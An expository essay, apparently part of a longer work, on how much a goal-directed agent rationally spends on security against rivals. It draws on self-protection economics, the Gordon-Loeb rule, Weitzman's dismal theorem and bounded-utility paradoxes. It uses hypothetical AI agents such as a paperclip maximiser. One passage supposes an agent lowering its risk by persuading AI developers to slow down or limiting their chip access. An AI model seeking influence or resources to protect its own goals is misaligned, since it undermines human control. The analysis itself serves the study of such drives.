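Economists call this kind of spending self-protection, meaning effort that makes a loss less likely. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the distinction in 1972, and *The impact of health insurance on self-protection of Chinese rural residents* restates their model. A person has an income of *I*₁ if they stay healthy and *I*₀ if they fall ill, and spends *r* on reducing the probability of illness, P(*r*). They choose *r* to maximise

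[1 − P(*r*)]·*U*(*I*₁ − *r*) + P(*r*)·*U*(*I*₀ − *r*).

At the best *r*, the gain from a slightly lower risk equals the cost of having slightly less income whether or not the person falls ill. The fixed-loss model has the same rule but holds the cost of each unit constant. In Ehrlich and Becker's model, the cost rises as the person spends more, because each unit of income matters more to someone who has less left. This rising cost is another reason for demand to level off.

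In Ehrlich and Becker's model, someone who pays for protection and suffers the loss anyway ends up worse off than if they had paid nothing. Protection therefore makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly worse, so people who dislike risk more don't always buy more protection. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that people who enjoy risk might have just as strong an incentive to protect themselves.

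Insurance can weaken that incentive. Healthcare Economist explains that an insurer will charge careful customers lower premiums if it can see how careful they are. If it can't, insurance tends to make customers less careful, because it narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Anything else that narrows this gap has the same effect. If the paperclip agent could easily make a new million after a defeat, and its goal allowed for the interruption, *L* might be 0.01 instead of 1. For α = 1, it would then want a security level of 100 instead of 1,000.

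### The 37% rule

The best-known result about how much to spend comes from information security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm whose data an attacker will breach with probability *v* unless the firm spends more on security. They studied two formulas for the risk that remains after the firm spends *z*:

*v*/(*az* + 1)^*b* and *v*^(*az*+1).

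The first is a power law in spending with tail index *b*, and the second is an exponential. Gordon and Loeb proved that in both cases the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

For the power law, the cap on the share of the expected loss worth spending on security is lower, at (*b*/(*b* + 1))^(*b*+1). This gives 30% for an index of 2 and 25% for an index of 1. Gordon and Loeb considered only indexes of at least 1, but the same algebra gives 19% for an index of 0.5. The cap falls as the tail gets heavier because spending does less to reduce heavy-tailed risks. Spending reaches the cap when security is so expensive that only a little is worth buying. The agents in the table, who can buy security cheaply, spend far smaller shares.

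*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates the case of index 1 with a hypothetical company that has data worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach, so it expects to lose $20 million. The first million dollars of security cuts the expected loss to $10 million, the second to $6.7 million, the third to $5 million and the fourth to $4 million. The company stops there because the fourth million saves only as much as it costs. It has spent $4 million, or 20% of its original expected loss.

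Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% cap holds far more widely. It requires only that the remaining risk be log-convex in spending, which means that each further unit of spending cuts the risk by no larger a percentage than the last. Power laws of any index meet this condition. Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose many independent protections are for sale, each of which removes some percentage of the remaining risk. A sensible buyer starts with those that remove the most per unit of cost, so the percentage removed by each further unit of spending falls.

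To prove this, let *z* be the best spending, *p* the risk that remains, and *q* the ratio of spending to the remaining expected loss, *z*/(*Lp*). At the stopping point, the last unit of spending saves one unit of expected loss, so it cuts the risk by a proportion of 1/(*Lp*). Each earlier unit must have cut it by at least that proportion, so the risk before any spending, *v*, must have been at least *p*·e^*q*. Since *z* = *qLp*, *z* is at most *q*e^(−*q*)·*Lv*. And *q*e^(−*q*) is never greater than 1/e, so the best spending is at most 1/e of the original expected loss, *Lv*.

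### Where the rule fails

Gordon and Loeb wondered whether the cap held for every smooth formula with diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. In his examples, a finite amount of spending can remove the threat completely, and the best amount to spend can be as high as 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% under a slightly looser definition of smoothness. To illustrate the extreme case, suppose a rival's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, *L* is 1, and each unit of security costs 0.0099. Each unit cuts the expected loss by 0.01, so the agent buys all 100, spending 0.99 to be perfectly safe.

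The largest shares therefore go to threats that defence can eliminate, which are nearly the opposite of heavy-tailed threats. A physical limit on rivals' strength could allow defence to eliminate the threat if the limit were low enough for the agent's protection to reach.

Start-up costs can also push the best level of spending above the cap. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already had some security and that even a tiny further investment would help. In the fixed-loss model, the first unit of security stops nobody, because every rival has a strength of at least 1. If *k* is a quarter of *L* and α is 1, the best level of security is 2, which costs half of *L* and leaves a risk of one half. The agent would do equally well by buying nothing, and at any higher price it should buy no security.

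None of these exceptions makes demand for security unlimited. An agent that buys no security expects to lose *vL*, so spending more than *vL* is never worthwhile. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because a firm facing one would not be indifferent to risk. That exclusion matters less when *L* is measured in utility, which already accounts for how bad the catastrophe would be, but *L* must still be finite.

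They also treated the attacker as a fixed hazard, like the sea. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) let the attacker respond. It sees how vulnerable the defender is and chooses how many attempts to make, given the cost of each and the possible gain. In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10, each attempt costs 1, and an attempt against the undefended system succeeds with a probability of 0.75. As the defender starts to spend, the attacker at first makes more attempts. The number peaks when the defender has spent about 2.15, then falls to zero at 6.88, which Ebel and Mitra call the price of deterrence. With these numbers, 6.88 is also the best amount for the defender to spend, and it is about four times the 1.74 that Gordon and Loeb's formula would recommend. *Economics and Optimal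 Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which uses a similar model, finds that a defender may reasonably spend as much as its entire potential loss.

A responsive rival can thus raise the demand for security considerably, but it also limits that demand, because spending more than deterrence requires brings no further benefit. Deterrence is worthwhile only if an attack costs the rival enough relative to what it would gain. If the gain in the example were a million times the cost of an attempt, deterrence would cost about 750,000 to protect something worth 10. The attacker would keep trying until it succeeded, and the defender would do best to spend nothing. This result depends on Ebel and Mitra's assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. That assumption fits a hacker guessing passwords one after another better than a rival whose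 strength is fixed, because a rival too weak to break through a defense today will also be too weak tomorrow, unless it grows stronger or the defense weakens.

Defences decay, but the fixed-loss model lets the agent buy protection once and keep it for ever. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds a rate at which defences become obsolete, so a defender has to keep spending to stay at the same level of protection. If that rate is constant, the yearly cost of maintaining a given level is proportional to that level. An agent that expects to keep paying this cost has a higher *k* and will choose less protection.

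## What changes if losses grow with the strength of the rival?

In the fixed-loss model, a rival that barely gets through the wall does as much damage as one a million times stronger. Suppose instead that a rival of strength *x* causes a loss of *x*^β if it gets through, where β controls how quickly losses grow with strength. If β is 0, the loss is fixed, as before, and if β is 1, a rival ten times as strong does ten times the damage.

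For an agent with no protection and a power-law belief with tail index α, the expected loss adds up each possible loss times its probability density:

∫₁^∞ *x*^β · α*x*^(−α−1) d*x* = α/(α − β), if α is greater than β.

If β is at least as large as α, the expected loss is infinite, even though any single rival does only finite damage. Rivals with strengths from 10 to 100 add at least as much to the expected loss as rivals from 1 to 10, rivals from 100 to 1,000 add at least as much again, and so on, so the total grows without limit.

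Protection up to a level *s* leaves an expected loss of *s*^(−(α−β)) · α/(α − β). This loss falls as the agent buys more security, but only as fast as it would with a tail index of α − β, so growing losses act much like a heavier tail. The table sets α to 1 and again assumes that each unit of security reduces the agent's utility by a millionth of a unit.

| β | Expected loss without protection | Best security level | Spent on protection | Remaining expected loss |
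|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 285,000 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

At the best level of security, the agent spends α − β times its remaining expected loss. When β is 0.9, it spends nearly 300 times as much as it would with a fixed loss, and its remaining expected loss is nearly 3,000 times as large. If β reaches 1, the remaining expected loss is infinite at every level of security, so the agent can no longer compare levels by adding spending and expected loss.

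### Goals that can lose without limit

The agent guarding a million paperclips cannot have an infinite expected loss. Its loss may grow with the rival's strength at first, for instance if a weak intruder takes only a few boxes, but it cannot exceed 1, which represents losing all the paperclips.

An agent can face unlimited losses only if its utility has no upper limit or no lower limit. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, might lose more to a stronger rival that took over more of the universe, but it couldn't lose more paperclips than it could ever have had. An agent that wants as few staples as possible has no such limit on its losses, because a stronger rival could always make more staples.

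Even an agent with finite resources can face unlimited losses if its utility falls towards minus infinity as those resources run out. For example, its utility might be −1/*c*, where *c* is the share of its resources it still has. Its utility is then −1 with everything intact, −10 with a tenth left and −1,000 with a thousandth left. If a rival of strength *x* leaves it with a share of 1/*x*, it loses *x* − 1, which for strong rivals is practically the same as the loss when β is 1. Economists often use utility functions of this shape, and the main debate about infinite expected losses concerns one family of them.

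### Weitzman's dismal theorem

This family of utility functions has the form *c*^(1−η)/(1 − η), where *c* is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Economists call it constant relative risk aversion, because a person with this utility would give up the same percentage of their wealth to avoid a gamble on a tenth of it, whether rich or poor. When η is 2, utility is −1/*c*. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is then 1/*c*², so halving someone's consumption makes the next unit four times as valuable. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

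Weitzman combined this utility function with a fat-tailed belief about future consumption. In his 2009 model, society consumes 1 unit today and an uncertain amount in about two centuries. The logarithm of future consumption, *y*, has the power-law tail that comes from estimating a bell curve's spread from a finite number of cases. He asked how much consumption people today should give up for one extra unit in the future that will arrive whatever the climate does.

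That price depends on the average marginal utility of future consumption. It is finite if people know the spread of the bell curve and infinite if they have to learn it. Consumption is e^*y*, so as *y* falls, marginal utility rises exponentially, as e^(−η*y*), while the probability of reaching *y* falls only as a power. If η is 2 and the spread is learned from ten cases, moving from *y* = −10 to *y* = −100, far out in the tail, makes an outcome about 10^11 times less likely and marginal utility about 10^78 times greater. Weitzman showed that the rise in marginal utility outweighs the fall in probability for any finite number of cases and any positive η, and called the result the dismal theorem.

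If an agent has to learn how widely its rivals' growth rates vary, its belief about their strength has a tail heavier than any power law, so its expected loss is also infinite for any β above zero.

Weitzman kept the price society should pay finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a parameter like the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. For an individual, he took this value to be very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. With η equal to 2, that puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. The value of civilisation ought to be higher, and a parameter of 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1%.

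The price of the sure unit is then finite, but it still grows without limit as the parameter rises. Raising the parameter from 100 to 1,000 increases marginal utility at the floor from about 10,000 to about a million, and Weitzman thought no one could hope to estimate the parameter more closely than to within an order of magnitude. The only real escape he accepted was knowing in advance that total damage has a limit, for instance because the risk affects only a small part of what someone owns. An agent with a thousand warehouses has that assurance about a burglar, but not about a rival that could take all of them.

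### An infinite price for the first unit

A sure unit of future consumption corresponds to resources hidden where no rival could ever find them. An agent with nothing else to fall back on might give up almost anything to hide the first small amount. Once it has some hidden, its consumption can never fall to zero, so hiding a little more has a finite value.

Horowitz and Lange (2014) made this objection to the dismal theorem in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*. They showed that wherever Weitzman's price is the right tool, society should spend only a finite amount on protection. Karp (2009) put the same argument in terms of slopes in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*. Weitzman's price is the slope of a curve at its starting point. An infinite slope there tells us almost nothing about how high the curve goes, though it does imply that the best amount to set aside is more than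 zero.

Karp considers a case in which society consumes 1 unit today and will consume 1 again in a century, except for a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. Society can set aside some of today's consumption, which will be available in a century whether or not the catastrophe happens. With η equal to 2, the expected value of a further unit in the catastrophe is 0.05/*a*², where *a* is the amount already set aside. This value is infinite when *a* is zero, but falls to 500 times the value of an ordinary unit once society has set aside 1%, and to 5 times once it has set aside 10%.

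The best amount to set aside is about 13% if society discounts future utility at 1% a year, 21% at 0.1%, and 22% with no discounting. Even if the catastrophe were far more likely, society would never set aside more than half, because doing so would leave it poorer today than in the worst possible future.

Millner generalised the result. Let *U*′ be marginal utility, δ the discount factor on future utility and *c* the uncertain future consumption. The gain from setting aside slightly more than *a* is

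*F*(*a*) = δ·E[*U*′(*c* + *a*)] − *U*′(1 − *a*),

where E stands for the average over all possible values of *c*. The first term is the benefit in the future and the second is the cost today. At *a* = 0 the dismal theorem makes the first term infinite, so *F* is infinitely positive. At *a* = 1 nothing remains for today, the second term is infinite, and *F* is infinitely negative. In between, *F* falls smoothly, because extra consumption is worth less to people who have more of it. It must therefore cross zero exactly once, at some amount between nothing and everything, and that amount is the best one.

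### Rivals that no protection could stop

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, objected that the dismal theorem contains no policy. It puts a price on a sure unit of consumption but does not model any action that would make the climate safer. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, separates the size of the expected loss from the choice of what to do about it.

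Nordhaus's test is to keep adding rarer events and see whether the best policy settles down. Suppose a planner who considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year would ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The planner then includes earthquakes with a chance of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, without converging, there is no best policy, and Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance. If the distance converges, the tail may still matter a good deal, but the planner can choose a best distance.

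The expected loss can fail this test even when the policy passes it. Asteroids might cause an infinite expected loss, but if nobody can do anything about the worst ones, they add the same loss to every policy and give no reason to prefer one over another. Similarly, rivals far too strong for any wall an agent could build may account for nearly all of its expected loss, but the agent can ignore them when deciding how high to build.

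Nordhaus also restated the theorem with a power law for 1/*c* instead of a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption. Whether the expected loss is finite then depends on the same comparison of α and β as in the rival model, with β equal to η − 1, so a fat tail alone does not make the loss infinite. One of his examples amounts to α = 2.5 and β = 1.5, which gives a finite expected loss, and another to α = 2 and β = 2.5, which gives an infinite one.

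Nordhaus also objected to the utility function. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 10^(−20) or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of this criticism by noting that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in all his own models. If this function produces absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's own results also depend on an assumption that nobody can check. Weitzman added that he cared more about his basic ideas than about the particular mathematics he had used to express them.

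### A limit on marginal utility

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed changing the assumption that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. It should become very large, since zero consumption usually means death, but not infinite. If marginal utility stops rising at some point, its average is finite no matter how fat the tail is.

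Pindyck compared two beliefs about warming by the end of the century, one with an exponential tail and one with a power-law tail. Under both, the chance of more than 4.5°C is about 10%. In his model, warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*. With η equal to 2, his formulas give the following averages for marginal utility, scaled so that its value without warming is 1.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
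|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

Society should pay more for protection when the average is higher, so if the limit is at 5°C, the thin-tailed belief justifies spending more. That belief gives moderate warming a higher probability (a 36% chance of exceeding 2°C, against 23% for the fat tail), and moderate warming counts for more once additional warming stops making things worse at the margin. Similarly, an agent whose possible losses level off early might buy more protection if it expects many middling rivals than if it expects mostly weak ones and a few very strong ones.

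The table also supports part of Weitzman's reply. Under the thin tail, the average hardly changes once the limit is above 10°C, while under the fat tail it more than doubles as the limit rises from 10°C to 30°C and keeps rising after that. Pindyck's change removes the infinity, but the answer still depends heavily on the limit when the tail is fat.

Pindyck also noticed that society has to pay for protection against every catastrophe out of the same income. If it faced twelve catastrophes and would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one, it could not pay 120% to avoid them all, so it would have to pay less for each. An agent that fears several kinds of rival has the same problem, however large its demand for protection against each one looks in isolation.

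### When protection only changes the odds

Karp's argument and Millner's proof both rely on a perfectly safe cache. Horowitz and Lange conclude more cautiously that if an investment's return is uncertain, what matters is how that return varies with marginal utility. Protection that fails exactly when the agent has least left does nothing to raise that amount above zero. Millner thought a perfectly safe transfer to the future was a very strong assumption for climate change, since carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. The assumption is at least as strong for rivals of unknown strength.

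He therefore considered spending that makes extreme outcomes rarer without ruling them out. In his model, spending a share *a* of today's resources changes the tail index of the distribution of warming, written here as α(*a*). The expected loss is finite only when α(*a*) is greater than β. An agent might similarly make very strong rivals less likely by persuading AI developers to slow down or by limiting their access to computer chips.

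For illustration, suppose α(*a*) = 1 + *a*, so that spending everything raises the index from 1 to 2. The table gives the expected loss, α/(α − β), for three values of β.

| Share spent | Tail index | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | infinite | infinite |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.45 | 16 | infinite |
| 75% | 1.75 | 1.4 | 7 | infinite |
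| 100% | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | infinite |

When β is 0.5, the expected loss is always finite, so the agent can weigh protection against other uses of its resources. It may well spend nothing on protection, since even spending its whole budget would reduce the expected loss by only a third.

With β at 1.5, the agent's expected loss is finite only if it spends more than half its budget. Spending more than half is infinitely better than spending half or less, provided that the agent can bear the cost. Above half, the agent weighs the benefit of more security against its cost as usual, and raising spending from 75% to 100% of the budget may not be worthwhile, so its demand for security is very large but has a limit.

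When β is 2.5, no amount of spending makes the expected loss finite. Millner thought nobody could rule this case out for the climate. If warming has a tail index of 1 and damage grows as the square of warming, as in Nordhaus's model, the expected loss is infinite for any η of 1.5 or more. With Weitzman's much steeper estimate of damage, an η of 1.15 is enough.

The last case does not require a heavy tail, because the infinity can come entirely from the utility function. Millner pointed out that for any η of 1 or more, any positive probability of zero consumption, however small, makes expected utility minus infinity. An agent with such a utility function and a thin-tailed belief therefore also has an expected utility of minus infinity if its protection always leaves some chance of total defeat, even one of 10^(−40).

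### Ranking options with infinite expected losses

When every option has an infinite expected loss, expected utility does not rank them. The expected utility is minus infinity whether the agent spends nothing, half its budget or all of it. An agent that only maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to spend all of its budget, or any of it. To conclude that it should spend everything, it needs an additional rule for comparing infinite losses.

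Economists already compare endless streams of benefits with a rule called the overtaking criterion. An analyst can apply it to rivals by comparing two options while ignoring all rivals above some cut-off strength, and then raising the cut-off. If one option is ahead at every cut-off beyond some point, it counts as the better one.

For spending that changes the odds, Millner showed that if this kind of rule gives a best policy in the last case, that policy must be to spend everything. As the cut-off moves outwards, extreme outcomes count for more, and the best amount to spend approaches the whole budget. But there may be no best policy. If the agent's utility today is −1/*c*, spending everything leaves it with nothing today, which is worse at every cut-off than spending any smaller share. Any smaller share, though, is worse than a slightly larger one once the cut-off is far enough out.

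A wall gives a different result, because it stops rivals weaker than itself but doesn't reduce the damage from stronger ones. Suppose α and β are both 1 and each unit of security costs a millionth, as in the first table. Raising the wall from 1,000 to 2,000 prevents an expected loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and costs 0.001. Rivals stronger than 2,000 do the same damage with either wall, so they don't affect the comparison. Raising the wall from one million to two million also prevents an expected loss of about 0.69 but costs 1. By the overtaking criterion, the best level is exactly one million, even though the remaining expected loss is infinite.

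If β is 1.5, the best level of security is 10^12. The marginal value of security stops falling only when β reaches 2. But an agent may run out of resources long before it reaches the best level. Suppose it has a million units of resources, each of which buys one unit of security, and all its other projects together are worth a utility of 1. If β is 0.5, it spends 1% of its budget on security, and that share shrinks as the budget grows. If β is 1, it spends its whole budget on security, and would do the same with a trillion units.

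In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord (2025) tries to give infinite expectations definite sizes by using the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite numbers to the ordinary ones and keep the usual rules of arithmetic. One of these infinite numbers, ω, stands for the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ord stops an integral at ω instead of letting it run to infinity. With α and β both equal to 1, the expected loss without a wall is then ln ω, and a wall of 1,000 reduces it to ln ω − ln 1,000. Both numbers are infinite, but the second is smaller by about 6.9, and the agent can compare that difference with the cost of the wall.

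The same method explains why changing the odds can lead to so much more spending. With β at 1.5, raising the tail index from 1 to 1.2 reduces the expected loss from 2(ω^0.5 − 1) to 4(ω^0.3 − 1). This reduction is infinite, so it outweighs any finite cost.

Ord's theory can rank only the options that the overtaking criterion can, unless the agent adds an arbitrary choice. If two options keep changing places as the cut-off moves outwards, their order depends on a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which determines which cut-offs count. Nobody can write down a particular one in full. The sizes the theory assigns also depend on how the agent sets up the integral. Stopping at a loss of ω instead of a strength of ω changes 2(ω^0.5 − 1) to 2(ω^(1/3) − 1).

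Ord mentions other proposals that rank such options without assigning each a number. One, by the philosopher Mark Colyvan (2008), takes the difference in value between two options in each possible situation and averages the differences. It gives the same result for the wall as the overtaking criterion.

Under all these rules, an infinite expected loss is worse than any loss a rival could actually cause, since every possible rival has finite strength. An agent should therefore accept a certain loss of any finite size, even 10^100, to avoid facing one unknown rival without protection. This is awkward, because the rival would almost certainly do far less damage. Ord discusses the corresponding problem for gambles with infinite expected gains, which violate the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. His best guess is that we must give up this principle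 when expectations are infinite.

Many decision theorists avoid infinite expectations by requiring utility to be bounded. Ord considers this premature because there are now other ways to handle infinite expectations, and a bound also changes how an agent ranks options whose outcomes are all finite.

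## Does a bounded utility function limit the demand?

The main argument for bounding utility comes from the axioms behind expected utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers prospect X to Z, and Z to Y. One of the axioms requires it to prefer Z to a gamble that gives X with a small enough probability and Y otherwise. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, point out that this fails if X has infinite expected utility, because any chance of X, however small, makes the gamble infinitely good and the agent prefers it to Z.

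The same thing happens with infinite losses. Let X now be an encounter with a rival that gives the agent an expected utility of minus infinity. The axiom requires the agent to prefer some gamble, with a tiny chance of X and complete success otherwise, to a poor but safe outcome. But any chance of X makes the gamble's expected utility minus infinity, so the agent always chooses the poor outcome.

An agent can restore the axiom either by excluding gambles with infinite expected utility, which rules out many power laws, or by having a bounded utility function. Arrow and Priebsch explore the second option and propose functions that are bounded above and below. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, published in 1954, already implied bounded utility, but he seems not to have realised this at first. Arrow and Priebsch recount that Savage described bounded utility as a reasonable but mathematically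 awkward assumption in the first edition of his book, then noted in a footnote to the second edition that his axioms imply it.

The conflict does not show which side to give up. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, found axioms that give every permitted gamble a finite expected utility without requiring utility to be bounded. An online essay, *Utility need not be bounded*, attributes the bound to the way the usual axioms handle infinite games, and modifies Savage's axioms to avoid it. But restricting the gambles does little to help an agent that believes it faces one of the forbidden ones, since it would have to change its belief about rivals because the belief is inconvenient.

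### Floors and ceilings

A utility function can have a floor, which limits how bad an outcome can be, or a ceiling, which limits how good one can be. Functions with constant relative risk aversion η never have both. When η is 1/2, utility is 2√*c*, which has a floor at zero and no ceiling. When η is 2, utility is −1/*c*, which has a ceiling at zero and no floor. The second function gives an infinite expected loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem despite its ceiling, because only a floor removes infinite expected losses. According to Millner, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1974 that if utility has a floor and each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the last, then every gamble with a finite average payoff has a finite expected utility.

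How much a floor on utility reduces the demand for security depends on how low the floor is. In one example, the belief follows a power law with α equal to 1, losses grow as *x*^1.5, and each unit of security again reduces utility by a millionth of a unit. A floor then caps losses at *M*.

| Greatest possible loss *M* | Expected loss without protection | Best security level | Spent on protection |
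|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10^6 | 298 | 10^6 | 1 |
| 10^12 | about 30,000 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 10^18 | about 3 million | 10^12 | 1 million |
| no floor | infinite | 10^12 | 1 million |

The first row is the fixed-loss model. Making the floor a million times deeper raises the best security level a thousandfold, until *M* reaches 10^18. Beyond that point the floor affects only rivals that the agent would not pay to stop anyway. So if we know only that an agent's utility has a floor, we can conclude that its expected loss is finite, but not whether it will spend 0.001 or a million on protection.

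Millner is more optimistic about what a bound can do. He cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky about agents with bounded utility functions. If such an agent prefers one option to another, there is some probability ε such that changing what happens in events rarer than ε will not reverse the preference. Millner concludes that a bound solves the problem for choosing policies, even if the floor is extremely deep. But the theorem does not give the size of ε. If the floor is at a loss of 10^12, an event with a probability of one in a billion can still add 1,000 to the expected loss.

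### The devil's tickets

A bound also has drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 0.999 probability of 10 years. The next ticket gives a 0.999² probability of 100 years, and each later one multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability by another 0.1%. Every swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

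Someone who accepts every such swap is reckless, because they will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because they pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to give up transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

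A ceiling on utility makes an expected-utility agent timid. Suppose *n* years of life have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first five tickets then have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.908, 0.988, 0.9960 and 0.9959, so the agent stops after three swaps, with a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. If that ticket works, it already gives a utility within 0.1% of the ceiling, so no larger prize can make up for another 0.1% of risk.

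Beckstead and Thomas also describe a negative version, in which the tickets give years of suffering. A negatively reckless agent would accept a certain loss of any size to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough loss. It could give up everything it has for protection against a single very unlikely rival. A floor on utility prevents this but makes the agent negatively timid. If a loss of *n* has a utility of −*n*/(*n* + 1), the agent would rather take a 99.8% chance of losing a billion than lose 1,000 for certain. The gamble will almost certainly make its loss a million times larger, but both losses are so close to the floor that the 0.2% chance of losing nothing matters more to the agent.

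### The case against timidity

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept for many kinds of goods, and negative timidity harder still, since each further year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the last. In one of their objections, an agent chooses between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. Option A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses A to avoid the extra second of misery.

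Another objection is that a bounded utility function can make the value of an act depend on things the agent cannot affect. If good lives in remote galaxies have already brought the world's value close to the ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Similarly, an agent that values paperclips anywhere in the universe, up to a ceiling, would care less about the paperclips in its own warehouse if it learned that distant aliens had made a great many.

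A ceiling on utility doesn't even stop an agent from pursuing long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The first of two policies would modestly benefit everyone alive, but only if the official history is true. The second would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that the first policy adds very little value. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected value, although it will almost certainly help nobody. An agent that guards a finished goal against improbable rivals is in a similar position, as is Soares's broom, which keeps working on a full cauldron in case it leaks.

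Recklessness also has serious problems. A reckless agent can rank a gamble above every one of its possible outcomes, as Ord also noted for infinite expectations. Given a few further weak assumptions, it also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has become almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible. If it were reckless, it would probably spend nearly all its resources looking for one instead of building a utopia, and would continue even as it became more certain of failure. The timid theories they examine avoid both problems.

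The objections to timidity are also weaker when the agent's goal is bounded. It seems wrong that the ten-billionth happy life should hardly matter, but an agent that wants exactly one million paperclips makes no mistake when it assigns no value to an additional one. Even if timidity is the wrong attitude to human lives, an AI system could have a bounded utility function, and its demand for security would follow from that function.

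### How a ceiling can raise the demand

A ceiling on utility can lead an agent to spend more on protection. Protection and the agent's goal compete for resources, and the ceiling limits how much the agent can gain by spending them on the goal.

The following model is a made-up illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real agents. An agent has a budget of *W* units and divides it between *s* for security and *y* for its goal. It survives with a probability of 1 − *s*^(−α), which is the usual power law. If it survives, its goal is worth 1 − *y*^(−γ), where a larger γ means that the goal approaches its ceiling of 1 more quickly. Defeat is worth 0. The agent maximises

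(1 − *s*^(−α)) · (1 − *y*^(−γ)).

When the budget is large, both factors are close to 1, and the agent does best to minimise the sum of the two shortfalls, *s*^(−α) + *y*^(−γ). It reaches the minimum when moving one more unit in either direction would make no difference:

α*s*^(−α−1) = γ*y*^(−γ−1).

If γ is greater than α, the goal's shortfall shrinks faster, and the share of the budget spent on security approaches 100% as the budget grows. The share approaches 0% if γ is smaller than α, and 50% if they are equal. The table sets α to 1 wherever the tail is a power law.

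| Value of the goal | Belief about the rival | Share on security, *W* = 10,000 | Share on security, *W* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *y*^(−3) | power law | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 − *y*^(−1) | power law | 50% | 50% |
| 1 − *y*^(−0.5) | power law | 13% | 4% |
| *y*, with no ceiling | power law | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 − *y*^(−1) | exponential tail | 0.2% | 0.003% |

In the first row, with a budget of 10,000, the agent spends only about 131 units on its goal. That brings the goal's value within half a millionth of its ceiling, while the risk of defeat is still about 1 in 10,000. Moving another 100 units from security to the goal would add about 0.0000004 to the goal's value and about 0.000001 to the risk, so the agent leaves them in security. The agent with no ceiling gains a whole unit of value from each unit it spends on its goal, so it spends only 100 units on security and accepts a 1% risk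 of defeat.

In the fixed-loss model, a ceiling changes both the possible loss *L* and the opportunity cost *k*. Without a ceiling, a richer agent has more to lose, but it still gives up one unit of value for each unit it spends on security, so *L*/*k* grows in proportion to *y*. With a ceiling, *L* never exceeds 1, but *k* falls so quickly as the agent gets richer that *L*/*k* grows roughly as *y*^(γ+1).

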